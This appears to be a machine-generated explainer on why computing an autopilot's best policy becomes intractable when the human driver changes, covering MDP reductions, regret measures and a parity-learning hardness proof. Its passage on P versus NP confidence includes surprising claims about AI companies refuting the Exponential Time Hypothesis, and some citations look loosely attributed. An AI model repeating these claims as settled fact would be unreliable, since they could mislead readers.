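# Why an autopilot's best policy becomes hard to compute when the driver adapts to it

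## The autopilot's decision problem, and why a driver who never changes makes it easy

A car's autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates while a person sits behind the wheel, supposedly ready to take over. How well the car drives depends on both of them. An autopilot that pulls out briskly to overtake works well if the driver lets it finish, but badly if the driver grabs the wheel halfway. If the autopilot drives smoothly enough to need no attention, the driver may soon stop watching the road. The designer therefore has to work out which way of driving works best given what the driver does.

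Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For the autopilot, the difficulty of computing the best policy depends almost entirely on how the driver behaves. If the driver behaves the same way on every trip, textbook methods find the best policy quickly. If the driver changes, particularly in response to the autopilot, several versions of the problem have no known efficient algorithm. The same mathematics applies to other programs that work alongside a person, such as assistive robots. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version described here, using as its example an autopilot that the driver can override.

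### Two agents and one car

Radanovic and colleagues expect a driver with a new autopilot to keep changing habits until the features become familiar. They warn that an autopilot that ignored those changes could become hazardous.

The model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states (where the car is, how fast it is going, what is around it), a set of actions, a table of transition probabilities and a table of rewards. It is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and the current actions, not on how the car got there. In the two-agent version, the autopilot picks an action a₁ and the driver picks an action a₂ at every step. The pair (a₁, a₂) is the joint action. It leads from state s to state s′ with probability P(s, a₁, a₂, s′) and brings a reward r(s, a₁, a₂) between 0 and 1. An override is a joint action in which the driver's action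 determines where the car goes, so the model needs no separate rule for it.

The autopilot and the driver receive the same reward, so they are partners. But Radanovic and colleagues do not assume that the driver is a good partner, and nothing in the model ensures it.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Let π₁ be the autopilot's policy and π₂ the driver's. The autopilot and driver make T trips together, and neither policy changes during a trip. The autopilot commits to π₁ at the start of each trip without knowing π₂. At the end of the trip, it observes π₂ and can choose a different π₁ for the next one.

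The autopilot also knows the full tables P and r from the beginning, and we assume it can read off the driver's whole policy after each trip. Both assumptions are generous. Radanovic and colleagues have in mind an AI system that describes its policy to the person, and trips long enough to reveal the person's policy. Real cars don't fully meet either condition. But the assumptions remove the ordinary difficulties of learning from scarce data, so any difficulty that remains must have another source.

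### Folding the driver into the road

Suppose now that the driver is stationary, meaning that π₂ is the same on every trip, and that the autopilot knows it. From the autopilot's side, such a driver is much like a crosswind, a source of chance with known odds. To get those odds, average over the driver's actions:

P′(s, a₁, s′) = Σ π₂(s, a₂) · P(s, a₁, a₂, s′)

r′(s, a₁) = Σ π₂(s, a₂) · r(s, a₁, a₂)

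Both sums run over the driver's possible actions a₂, so the driver no longer appears on the left-hand side of either equation. The result is an ordinary MDP with one decision maker, and its best policy is the autopilot's best response to this driver. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022), a paper on modelling human partners, makes the same reduction for any number of agents, treating the others as "part of the transition dynamics of the environment" once their policies are given.

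The averaging works only because π₂ depends on the state alone. If the driver's probabilities also depended on the autopilot's policy, each candidate policy would have its own table P′.

A toy case with two states shows how the method works. The car is either on open road or stuck behind a lorry. Each step on open road earns a reward of 1, and with probability 0.2 the car then comes up behind a lorry. Behind the lorry, the autopilot can stay there for a reward of 0.4, or it can pull out. If it pulls out and the driver allows it, the step still earns 0.4 and the car is on open road at the next step. If the driver overrides, the car lurches back into its lane, the reward is 0 and the lorry is still in front. This driver allows three out of four overtakes.

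Folding the driver in gives a probability of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75 that pulling out leads to open road, and an average immediate reward of 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.3. On immediate reward alone, then, pulling out loses to staying put, 0.3 against 0.4. To bring in the future, give a reward one step away 0.9 times the weight of a reward now, a reward two steps away 0.9² times, and so on. Let v(lorry) and v(open) stand for the total weighted reward that the best policy collects from each state. The best policy's values are the smallest numbers that satisfy three inequalities, one for each real option:

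- stay put: v(lorry) ≥ 0.4 + 0.9 · v(lorry)
- pull out: v(lorry) ≥ 0.3 + 0.9 · [0.75 · v(open) + 0.25 · v(lorry)]
- drive on: v(open) ≥ 1 + 0.9 · [0.8 · v(open) + 0.2 · v(lorry)]

Each inequality means that the best policy does at least as well as taking one particular option now and acting optimally afterwards. The solution is about 7.95 for the lorry and 8.68 for open road. At those values the inequality for pulling out holds with equality and the one for staying put is strict, so the autopilot should pull out. Staying behind lorries for ever would be worth only 4.

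If the driver allows one overtake in ten, the same calculation favors staying put, which is worth 4, over persistent overtaking, which is worth about 2.7. The two options are equally good when the driver allows roughly 17 overtakes in a hundred. *Efficient Planning in Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2023) makes the same point with a small example in which the first agent's best action depends on which of two policies the second agent follows. So an autopilot needs the right π₂, but once it has π₂, it can compute its best policy with arithmetic alone.

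### How easy is easy?

Minimising a sum subject to inequalities of this kind is a linear program, and general algorithms for linear programs have existed for decades. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013), a survey that dates from 1995, explains that an MDP with N states and M actions gives a linear program with N variables and NM constraints. An MDP with 100 states and two actions has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10³⁰, but solving a linear program with 100 variables and 200 constraints finds the best policy without searching through them all.

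In practice people rarely use general linear programming here because, as Littman and colleagues observe, the versions with a guaranteed running time are slow. A common alternative is policy iteration, which starts with any policy, computes its values, switches to a better action in every state that has one, and repeats until nothing improves. With a fixed discount factor (the 0.9 above), this too finishes in a reasonable number of rounds. But a variant that changes only one state per round, always the lowest-numbered state that can be improved, can go through 2^(N/2−2) policies on some MDPs before it reaches the best one. For 100 states, that is over 10¹⁴ policies. The problem still counts as easy, because a problem is easy if at least one efficient algorithm solves it.

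Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that efficient methods exist for the usual ways of adding up rewards: over a set number of steps, with future rewards discounted, or as a long-run average. They also showed that splitting the work among many processors most likely cannot speed it up very much. Littman and colleagues left open whether the number of arithmetic steps could depend only on the numbers of states and actions, and not on how many digits the probabilities have. *A New Complexity Result on Solving the Markov Decision Problem* later showed that it can when the discount factor is fixed, with a bound that grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of states.

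A stationary driver makes the problem easy relative to the number of states but does not reduce that number, which can be enormous. Fifty yes-or-no facts about the road already make about 10¹⁵ states.

One way to get π₂ is to learn it from recorded human behavior. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll and colleagues trained a program to imitate recorded human players of a cooperative cooking game, made the imitation a fixed part of the game, and trained an agent on the resulting one-player problem. In most kitchen layouts, this agent did better with a simulated human partner than agents trained without any human model. It still did worse than an agent trained directly with that simulated partner, which Carroll and colleagues attributed to errors in the imitation. This shortfall comes from the data, and more computing power would not remove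 it, because the agent would still be finding the best response to an inaccurate π₂.

Some recent work still assumes an unchanging partner. In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), the AI agent does not know which partner it has drawn from a population, but the partner's policy stays fixed throughout an episode while the agent learns about it.

### What "intractable" means

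Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every instance of it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the instance's size, n. Doubling n multiplies the work by eight if the number of steps grows as n³, whereas increasing n by just one doubles the work if it grows as 2ⁿ. With 2ⁿ growth, an instance of size 100 is already too large to solve in practice.

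For many problems, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm or proved that none exists. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known method is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, but checking a proposed group is quick. The class NP consists of problems whose correct answers can be verified quickly, and the class P consists of those that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Whether the two classes are the same is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

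A reduction connects such problems by quickly translating every instance of problem A into an instance of problem B, so that a solution to the B instance yields a solution to the A instance. Anyone with a fast algorithm for B then has a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Folding a stationary driver into the environment is also a reduction, and it makes the autopilot's problem easy by turning it into one with a known fast solution. A hardness proof instead starts from a problem that people already believe to be hard and translates it into the problem of an autopilot with a driver who adapts.

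What such a proof establishes depends on the problem it starts from. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997), in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, separate variants of MDP planning that are "probably intractable" from variants that are provably so. The probably intractable variants are at least as hard as every problem in NP, or in some larger class that no one has proved to be different from P. The provably intractable ones are at least as hard as every problem in a class known to be strictly larger than P.

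Most of the hardness results about changing drivers are of the probable kind. They show that no efficient algorithm exists unless some assumption fails, so they deserve about as much confidence as that assumption. Fortnow is confident that P and NP differ, though he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his own confidence at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a respectable but stronger conjecture about how slow any algorithm for certain NP problems must be. He raised it a point after both companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

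Intractability is also a claim about the worst case. Fortnow points out that even if P ≠ NP, programs could still work well on the instances people care about. If its assumption holds, a hardness proof for the autopilot rules out any single efficient method that works for every road and every driver the model allows. It doesn't show whether the drivers on actual roads are among the hard cases.

### Two kinds of regret

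When the driver changes from trip to trip, "the best policy" is no longer well defined, because a policy that suits the driver on Monday may not suit them on Friday. Researchers therefore compare the autopilot with the best single policy it could have kept throughout, and call the shortfall regret. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of trips T, which means the average regret per trip shrinks towards zero.

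Take an autopilot with two policies, quiet and alerting. The alerting one chimes and asks for a hand on the wheel every so often. The driver either watches the road or drifts off. The reward per trip is:

| | Driver watches | Driver drifts |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet autopilot | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Alerting autopilot | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Chimes are annoying, so whatever the driver does, quiet scores higher. But this driver drifts under a quiet autopilot and watches under an alerting one. (Ignore the first trip or two, while the driver settles into the habit.)

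An autopilot that is always quiet earns 0.5 a trip, and its driver drifts. External regret compares this with what another policy would have earned if the driver had behaved the same way. Alerting a drifting driver earns 0.4, so the autopilot's external regret is zero. Policy regret also accounts for how the driver would have reacted to the other policy. Under constant alerts, the driver would have watched and the autopilot would have earned 0.8, so its policy regret is 0.3 a trip, or 30 after a hundred trips.

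In symbols, let u(π, d) be the reward for a trip on which the autopilot uses policy π and the driver does d. Let πₜ and dₜ be what the two actually did on trip t, and let dₜ(π) be what the driver would have done on trip t had the autopilot used π from the start. Then

external regret = max over π of Σ u(π, dₜ) − Σ u(πₜ, dₜ)

policy regret = max over π of Σ u(π, dₜ(π)) − Σ u(πₜ, dₜ)

where each sum runs over the T trips. For a stationary driver dₜ(π) and dₜ are the same thing, the two regrets coincide, and the policy from the linear program brings both to zero.

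Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) introduced policy regret in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* because they thought the older measure, external regret, lost much of its meaning once the other side reacts. External regret compares the autopilot's performance with a situation that could never happen, in which the autopilot acts differently but the driver still responds to what it actually did. An algorithm can even achieve low external regret by provoking a response so bad that every alternative looks equally poor.

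In the example, no autopilot can keep both regrets low. Quiet beats alerting against any given behaviour of the driver, so low external regret requires an autopilot that is quiet on nearly every trip, and such an autopilot has policy regret of about 0.3 a trip. Constant alerting has no policy regret, but it has external regret of 0.2 a trip, because a quiet trip would have earned 1.0 with the driver watching. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that such conflicts can arise in general. They also found that the conflict disappears when both sides use learning rules that barely respond to any short run of recent rounds. However, policy regret in that result counts only the other side's reaction to those recent rounds, so it would not capture the effect of a driver's attention fading over months.

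Arora, Dekel and Tewari showed that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. Their proof needs only an opponent whose reaction to the first move is permanent. For example, one driver might become permanently dissatisfied with the autopilot if it issues alerts on the first trip, and stay content otherwise. Another might become permanently dissatisfied if the first trip has no alerts. A faster computer would not help, because the autopilot cannot tell which driver it has until the first trip is over, and by then no later choice can repair the damage.

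This objection does not apply to external regret, which takes the driver's souring as given. In the setting of Radanovic and colleagues, computation is the only obstacle to keeping external regret sublinear. An autopilot with unlimited computing power could always do so by working out, after each trip, how each of its policies would have fared against the driver it had just observed, and favouring those with the best record. With 100 states and two actions, it would have to update about 10³⁰ scores per trip.

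Radanovic and colleagues use external regret as their measure. They concede that it can become less useful when the driver adapts, and they add a condition on the MDP under which low external regret still guarantees a good joint result. Their hardness theorem shows that an efficient algorithm is unlikely to keep external regret sublinear against a driver who changes abruptly between trips.

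## A driver who changes abruptly between trips: the proof of intractability

Radanovic and colleagues measure how abruptly a driver changes with one number, the policy change magnitude ρ₂. For each state and each pair of consecutive trips, they add up the absolute changes in the driver's action probabilities, and ρ₂ is the largest of these totals. A driver who overrides 10% of lane changes on Monday and 15% on Tuesday has moved two probabilities (overriding and allowing) by 0.05 each, for a total of 0.1. The maximum is 2, reached for example when a driver switches from always allowing lane changes to always overriding them.

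A second number, the influence I₂, measures how strongly a change in the driver's policy can change where the car goes. It is 0 if the driver affects only the reward, and 1 if a change in the driver's policy can carry over fully to the car's movement, as when the driver can take the wheel.

The hardness theorem applies when ρ₂ stays above some fixed positive constant however many trips there are, and I₂ = 1. Suppose that under these conditions some algorithm computes the autopilot's policies in time polynomial in the number of states |S| and the number of trips T, and that its external regret is at most a polynomial in |S| times T^β, for some β below 1. A regret of |S|⁵ · T^0.9 would qualify. Then there is also a polynomial-time algorithm, with regret of the same form, for the problem of online agnostic parity learning. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers in the area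 believe none exists.

The proof is a chain of reductions. An efficient autopilot would give an efficient way to choose routes on a map that changes every day. That route-choosing method would give an efficient predictor of parities, which would solve a problem called learning parity with noise. The chain is easiest to follow starting with parities.

### Finding a hidden subset of bits

Someone secretly chooses a subset of the positions in an n-bit string. The parity of a string is 1 if it has an odd number of ones in those positions, and 0 otherwise. A learner sees random n-bit strings, each labelled with its parity, and has to work out the subset.

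Let n be 3 and the hidden subset {1, 3}. The string 110 has a one in position 1 and a zero in position 3, so its label is 1. The label of 011 is also 1, and the label of 111 is 0. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for positions in the subset and 0 for the others. Each example is then an equation, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0:

- 110 with label 1: s₁ + s₂ = 1
- 011 with label 1: s₂ + s₃ = 1
- 111 with label 0: s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

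Adding the first equation to the third gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. This is Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations, and it takes roughly n³ steps for n bits.

In learning parity with noise, each label is wrong with a fixed probability, say 10%. If the label of 111 comes out as 1, the same three steps give s₃ = 0, s₂ = 1 and s₁ = 0. The answer is now {2}, which shares no element with the right subset.

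Elimination fails even with more examples, because it adds equations together and the errors accumulate. A sum of k equations is wrong whenever an odd number of the k labels are wrong. At 10% noise, the probability of that is ½(1 − 0.8ᵏ), which is 45% for ten equations and 49.4% for twenty. With hundreds of bits, elimination adds so many equations that the results are little better than coin tosses. Another approach is to draw fresh batches of n examples until one has no errors. For 100 bits, about one batch in 38,000 is error-free, which is still manageable, but for 1,000 bits it is fewer than one in 10⁴⁵.

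Checking a proposed subset is easy, because on fresh examples the right subset agrees with about 90% of the labels and any other subset with about half. The hard part is finding the right one among 2ⁿ candidates. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2013) gives 2^O(n/log n) as the best known running time, and Radanovic and colleagues gave the same figure in 2019. This improves on trying every subset only by a logarithmic factor in the exponent. For 1,000 bits, n/log₂ n is about 100, so the number of steps is around 2¹⁰⁰ even if the constant hidden in the O is 1. Cryptographers are confident enough that the problem is hard to have built encryption schemes on it.

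### From bits to lanes

In online agnostic parity learning, the learner sees one string at a time, predicts its label and then sees the actual label. "Agnostic" means that the labels need not come from a parity. The learner's regret is the number of mistakes it makes minus the number it would have made by always predicting with the best single subset.

A learner with sublinear regret in this game could also solve learning parity with noise. Suppose it receives examples with noisy labels given by the parity of a hidden subset. Predicting with the true parity gets 10% of the labels wrong, so after enough rounds the learner's average error rate is barely above 10%. Where the learner disagrees with the true parity, it is wrong 90% of the time instead of 10%, so each disagreement adds 0.8 mistakes on average. If its error rate is 12%, it therefore disagrees with the true parity on only 0.02/0.8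 = 2.5% of strings. The subset can then be recovered by comparing the learner's predictions for pairs of strings that differ in one position. If the predictions usually differ, that position is in the subset.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues turned the parity game into a problem about choosing routes. In driving terms, a car starts in lane A of a road with two lanes, A and B, divided into n + 1 sections. Each day has its own string. Between section i and section i + 1, the car may choose whether to change lanes if bit i of the string is 1, but must keep its lane if the bit is 0. At the end of the road, the car earns a reward of 1 if it is in the lane that matches the day's label, which is lane A for 0 and lane B for 1. Otherwise it earns nothing.

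The lane serves as a one-bit memory. Lane A means that the count of ones in the chosen positions is even so far, and lane B means that it is odd. For the subset {1, 3}, the matching policy is to change lanes after sections 1 and 3 whenever the road allows it, and never to change after section 2. Four days on this road go as follows:

| String | Label | Lane in sections 1 to 4 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
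| 110 | 1 | A, B, B, B | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | A, A, A, B | 1 |
| 111 | 0 | A, B, B, A | 1 |
| 101 | 1 (wrong: the parity is 0) | A, B, B, A | 0 |

The policy earns the reward exactly when the parity for {1, 3} matches the label. Every other subset has a policy that works the same way, so a road with only 2n + 2 states allows 2ⁿ policies that behave differently. An efficient algorithm that did nearly as well as the best of these policies would also predict labels nearly as well as the best subset. The lane in which the car finishes would give the algorithm's prediction for a string.

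### A driver who redraws the map

In the model of Radanovic and colleagues, only the driver's policy varies from trip to trip, so the driver has to play the part of the changing map. The proof gives the driver nine actions:

- One action leaves the car where it is, with no reward.
- Two actions steer the car into lane A of the next section, one with reward 0 and one with reward 1.
- Two actions do the same for lane B.
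- Four actions let the autopilot pick the lane, one for each way of attaching a reward of 0 or 1 to its two choices.

With these actions, a driver's policy can copy any day's map. The driver overrides the autopilot and steers the car where the map has only one way forward, and lets the autopilot choose where it has two. For the string 110, the driver lets the autopilot choose after sections 1 and 2, then keeps the car in its current lane after section 3. At the finish, the driver picks an action with reward 1 in lane B and one with reward 0 in lane A. The car then returns to the start and repeats the course, so the average reward per step measures how well the autopilot's policy suits that day's map.

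The autopilot can be used to predict parities even though it commits to its policy before it knows anything about the day's driver. When a new string arrives, the predictor runs the committed policy on that string's map and uses the lane where the car finishes as its prediction. Once the true label is known, it determines the driver's actions at the finish, and the autopilot receives the complete driver policy as its observation for that trip. Each step is quick. If the autopilot's algorithm is efficient and has sublinear regret, the parity predictor built from it is also efficient and has sublinear regret.

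### Why small changes are enough

The driver described so far can switch from one action to a completely different one overnight, which is the largest change possible. The action that leaves the car where it is makes a much smaller change sufficient. In every state along the road, the driver takes that action with probability 1 − ρ₂ on every trip, whatever the map. Only with the remaining probability ρ₂ does the driver take the action that copies the map. Policies for two different days then differ only in this small part. (Counted by the definition above, the change can reach 2ρ₂, because one action loses ρ₂ and another gains it. Halving the driver's probability of moving corrects for this and doesn't affect the argument.)

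The car now waits about 1/ρ₂ steps in each state. If ρ₂ is 0.01, the four moves of the three-bit course take about 400 steps instead of four. This delay is the same for every autopilot policy, including the best one, so average reward per step and regret both fall by a factor of about 100. But a constant factor cannot make linear regret sublinear, so an autopilot with sublinear regret on the slowed-down road would also have sublinear regret on the original one.

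A fixed limit on how fast the driver changes therefore does not make the problem tractable, however strict the limit is. The problem can still be hard if the driver's habits shift by at most 1% from one trip to the next but never stop shifting. The construction no longer proves hardness only if the limit shrinks as the number of trips grows. If ρ₂ is T^(−α) for some positive α, the total reward at stake over T trips is only about T^(1−α). Even an autopilot that learns nothing then has sublinear regret on this road, and efficient algorithms do exist for drivers who change this gradually.

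### A driver who pays no attention to the autopilot

The strings and labels in this proof can all be fixed before the first trip, so the driver does not adapt to the autopilot. Arbitrary change between trips is enough to make the problem hard. External regret and policy regret are equal here, because the driver would have behaved identically under any other autopilot policy. An efficient algorithm is therefore just as unlikely to guarantee sublinear policy regret as sublinear external regret.

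The problem can be hard even when the driver's changes between trips follow no trend. *Hardness of Online Sleeping Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Kale, Lee and Pál, 2015) lists the 2013 lower bound for route choice among those that still hold when each day's map and rewards are drawn from a single fixed probability distribution. The equivalent driver starts each day in a random mood, with the same odds every day, and stays in it for the whole trip.

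A driver who changes abruptly between trips could be described as having one fixed policy that includes a random choice at the start of each trip. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020) took this view in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, a paper about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They proved that learning a best response to an opponent with a fixed policy is as hard as learning parity with noise, if the opponent's actions can depend on earlier events in the same episode. Their opponent draws a random string and its noisy label before the first move, spells out the string through its actions, and uses its last action to set the reward according to the label. Each player has two actions, and each step of the game has two states. The learner has to come within ε of the best response with probability at least one half, in time polynomial in the size of the game and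 1/ε. Before the episode begins, the learner could be told every action the opponent will take except the last, and it would not help.

The result that a stationary driver makes the problem easy doesn't apply to the moody driver, because it requires a driver whose actions depend only on the current state. Averaged over many trips, the moody driver's behaviour looks like a series of coin tosses. After section 1, the driver lets the autopilot choose on half of all trips, and at the finish lane B gives the reward on half of all trips. Calculated from these averages, every autopilot policy has a value of 0.5 per run of the course, but with 10% noise the policy for the hidden subset actually achieves 0.9. Averaging each state separately discards the relationship between the driver's early actions and the final reward, which the autopilot needs.

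In the same class of games, Bai and colleagues found efficient algorithms for learning an equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player gains by changing only their own. An autopilot could use such a policy as a precaution, treating the driver as an opponent and securing the best reward it can guarantee whatever the driver does. It is harder to compute a policy that does as well as the actual driver would allow. On the two-lane road the precaution guarantees nothing, because a hostile driver could leave the car where it is for ever.

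### A retracted claim and its replacement

Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour had already claimed in 2004 that learning is computationally hard when the transition probabilities change arbitrarily. In a March 2013 preprint, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári argued that the proof seemed to have gaps. It assumed that the learner picks a complete deterministic policy before seeing the current state, whereas a learner in that setting only has to pick an action for the state it is in. The proof also used deterministic transitions, while the preprint dealt with systems in which the starting state gradually stops mattering. Abbasi-Yadkori and his colleagues therefore called it an open problem whether an efficient algorithm with sublinear regret exists.

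The parity proof appeared later that year in the NIPS conference version of the paper, which kept the same title and added two authors, Varun Kanade and Yevgeny Seldin. In a footnote, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues report that the proof of the 2004 claim contained an error and that the claim has been retracted. Radanovic and colleagues built directly on the 2013 theorem, adding the driver whose nine actions imitate the changing map and the trick that makes small changes enough.

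### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that learning parity with noise is hard, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, the problem would be easy, because a proposed subset is quick to check. But nobody has shown that the problem is hard if P ≠ NP, so the theorem's conclusion is somewhat less certain than P ≠ NP.

A related problem offers some support, though its hardness rests on a different assumption. Kale and colleagues studied the choice of a route when some roads are closed each day, and compared the learner with each fixed route only on the days when that route was open. They showed that an efficient algorithm with sublinear regret could also efficiently learn any formula in disjunctive normal form, which is true when all the conditions in at least one of its groups hold. Whether such formulas can be learned efficiently is a long-standing open question,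 and the best known method takes 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, ignoring smaller factors. Their setting has no driver, so the result does not automatically carry over to the autopilot.

The theorem is also about the worst case, in which the reward at the end of the trip depends on whether the driver left certain choices to the autopilot an odd or even number of times. Nothing in the proof suggests that people drive like this. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also found that the hardness depends on the map and the rewards varying together. If the maps are arbitrary but the rewards come from a fixed distribution, an efficient algorithm exists, and its regret grows only as the square root of T. The problem is also manageable when the maps are random and the rewards are arbitrary. In the three-bit example, the string is the map and the label is the reward, and the only thing to learn is how the label depends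 on the string.

The difficulty also depends on the number of distinct maps. The same paper gives an efficient algorithm whose regret is proportional to that number times roughly √T, so regret is sublinear as long as the number of maps grows more slowly than √T. The hardness proof uses about as many maps as there are trips, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues left open whether the cases in between are hard. A driver with a dozen moods over many thousands of trips is therefore probably not a hard case, even if the moods follow no pattern.

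The obstacle is computation, not a shortage of data. If each trip's reward lies between 0 and 1, an autopilot with enough computing power to score all N of its policies after every trip is guaranteed, by the standard bound, a regret of at most √(T · ln N / 2) over T trips. A 100-bit road has 2¹⁰⁰ lane policies, yet the average regret would fall below 0.05 after about 14,000 trips, which a commuter makes in under thirty years.

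Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for MDPs in general, provided that the system forgets its starting state at a steady rate. Their algorithm is efficient only when it has few policies to compare, and forgetting alone doesn't make the computation easier. The two-lane road doesn't forget its starting state in this way, but it would if the car were sent back to the start with a small probability, about ρ₂/n, at every step. Every policy would then lose about the same share of its reward, so the best policy would stay the best and be no easier to find.

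### If the driver's policy is never revealed

So far the autopilot has seen the driver's whole policy after each trip. Radanovic and colleagues leave the case of partial information, such as a noisy estimate of that policy, to future work. If the autopilot sees only where the car goes and what reward it earns, a driver who changes between trips can defeat even an autopilot with unlimited computing power, as a variation on the two-lane road shows.

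The proof uses a secret sequence of n choices, each of them A or B. A trip earns a reward of 1 if the autopilot makes exactly these choices and 0 otherwise. In each section of the road, one lane means "all correct so far" and the other means "already wrong", and the driver steers the car into the appropriate lane after every choice. But before each trip, the driver tosses a coin for every section to decide which lane has which meaning. The autopilot doesn't know the results, so it can't learn from the lanes whether its choices were correct.

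The only useful information is the reward at the end of each trip, which tests one sequence out of 2ⁿ. With 30 sections, there are about a billion sequences. After a million trips, the autopilot has at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of having found the right one, while the best fixed policy would have earned a reward on every trip.

If the autopilot could see the driver's policy after a trip, it could work out the secret from that trip alone. If it could see only the driver's actions, it could find the whole sequence within about n trips. The driver's action depends on the autopilot's choice only until the autopilot makes a mistake, so the autopilot could tell where it first went wrong. The parity driver would remain hard, because there is no known efficient way to find the hidden subset even when the autopilot sees everything that driver does.

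## A driver who changes gradually: learning from recent trips

Radanovic and colleagues avoid their own hardness result by requiring the driver to change less per trip when there are more trips. The policy change magnitude ρ₂ must be at most a constant times T^(−α), where T is the number of trips and α is some number above 0. With a constant of 1 and 10,000 trips, α = 1/2 limits the change to 0.01 per trip, and α = 1 limits it to 0.0001.

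The first of these drivers can still change a lot in total. At 0.01 per trip, the changes over 10,000 trips can add up to 100, while shifting from always allowing lane changes to always overriding them takes a change of only 2. The driver could therefore shift from one extreme to the other fifty times, taking 200 trips each time. With α = 1, the total change is at most 1, which is half of one shift.

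For a driver who changes gradually, Radanovic and colleagues give two polynomial-time algorithms with sublinear external regret. Both choose the autopilot's policy using only recent trips.

### How far a change in the driver reaches

Two properties of the car and driver decide how well this works. One is the influence I₂, which already appeared in the hardness theorem. Its exact definition is:

I₂ = max ‖P(π₁, π₂) − P(π₁, π₂′)‖ / ‖π₂ − π₂′‖

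Here P(π₁, π₂) is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. As with ρ₂, the double bars mean adding up the absolute differences in each state and taking the largest total. The maximum is over all autopilot policies and all pairs of driver policies.

Suppose the autopilot pulls out when the car is stuck behind a lorry, and the driver goes from allowing 75% of overtakes to allowing 65%. The probabilities of allowing and overriding each change by 0.1, a total of 0.2. The probability of reaching open road falls by 0.1 and the probability of staying behind the lorry rises by 0.1, also a total of 0.2. The ratio of the second total to the first is 1. If the car ignored half of the driver's overrides, the ratio would be 0.5.

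The other property is the mixing time ω, which describes how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. If the same car and driver start from two different states, the probabilities of where the car is will differ between the two cases. Each step multiplies that difference by at most e^(−1/ω). On the road with the lorry, the difference shrinks most slowly when the autopilot never pulls out. The factor is then 0.8, so ω is about 4.5. With ω = 10, each step removes at least 9.5% of the difference, and at most about 1% is left after 46 steps.

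Radanovic and colleagues assume that the same finite ω applies to every pair of policies. Each pair then has a long-run average reward per step, η, that doesn't depend on where the trip started. They use these averages to measure regret.

### One learner for each state

Scoring every policy after every trip takes far too long. In the 2000s, Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour found a way to avoid this by putting a separate small learner in each state, which chooses only among the actions available there. With 100 states and two actions in each, the autopilot keeps 200 scores.

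Each learner scores its actions with Q-values, which take the rest of the trip into account. The Q-value of action a₁ in state s is the expected total, over all later steps, of each step's reward minus the average reward η, if the autopilot takes a₁ now and follows its current policy afterwards. After each trip, the autopilot observes the driver's policy, treats it as part of the road, and computes all the Q-values by standard methods.

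Suppose the autopilot currently always pulls out from behind lorries and the driver allows three overtakes in four. The average reward is about 0.85 per step. When the car is behind a lorry, pulling out has a Q-value of −0.58 and staying put has a Q-value of −1.03. Both are negative because the car has already lost time, but pulling out is better by 0.45.

These local scores add up to the quantity that matters. Let πₜ be the autopilot's policy on trip t and π any policy to compare it with. Then

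ηₜ(π) − ηₜ(πₜ) = Σ dₜ(s) · [Qₜ(s, π) − Qₜ(s, πₜ)]

where the sum runs over the states, Qₜ(s, π) is the average Q-value of the actions that π chooses in s, and dₜ(s) is the share of time that the car would spend in s under π with that day's driver. If the driver has no influence on where the car goes, dₜ(s) is the same on every trip. An autopilot whose learners all have low regret then has low regret overall, and Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour's method works even if the rewards change arbitrarily.

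This argument fails when the driver has influence, because the weights dₜ(s) also change. A learner may do well on average in a state but badly on the trips when that state has a large weight. Radanovic and colleagues therefore prove that, for any fixed autopilot policy, the weights change by at most I₂ · ρ₂ / (1 − e^(−1/ω)) in total between consecutive trips. If the driver changes gradually, the weights are nearly constant over a short run of trips, so the argument nearly holds.

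The denominator also explains why the hardness proof still worked with a small but fixed ρ₂. Slowing the car down made ρ₂ small but raised the mixing time in proportion, so the weights could still change completely from one day to the next.

### Restarts, and a smoother alternative

The learner in each state uses optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader. "Follow the leader" means choosing the action with the highest total Q-value so far. The regulariser keeps the learner from putting all its probability on that action too early, and a learning rate ε sets how quickly the probability shifts towards it. "Optimistic" means that the learner counts the most recent Q-values twice, once as history and once as a forecast of the next trip, which is usually good when the driver changes gradually.

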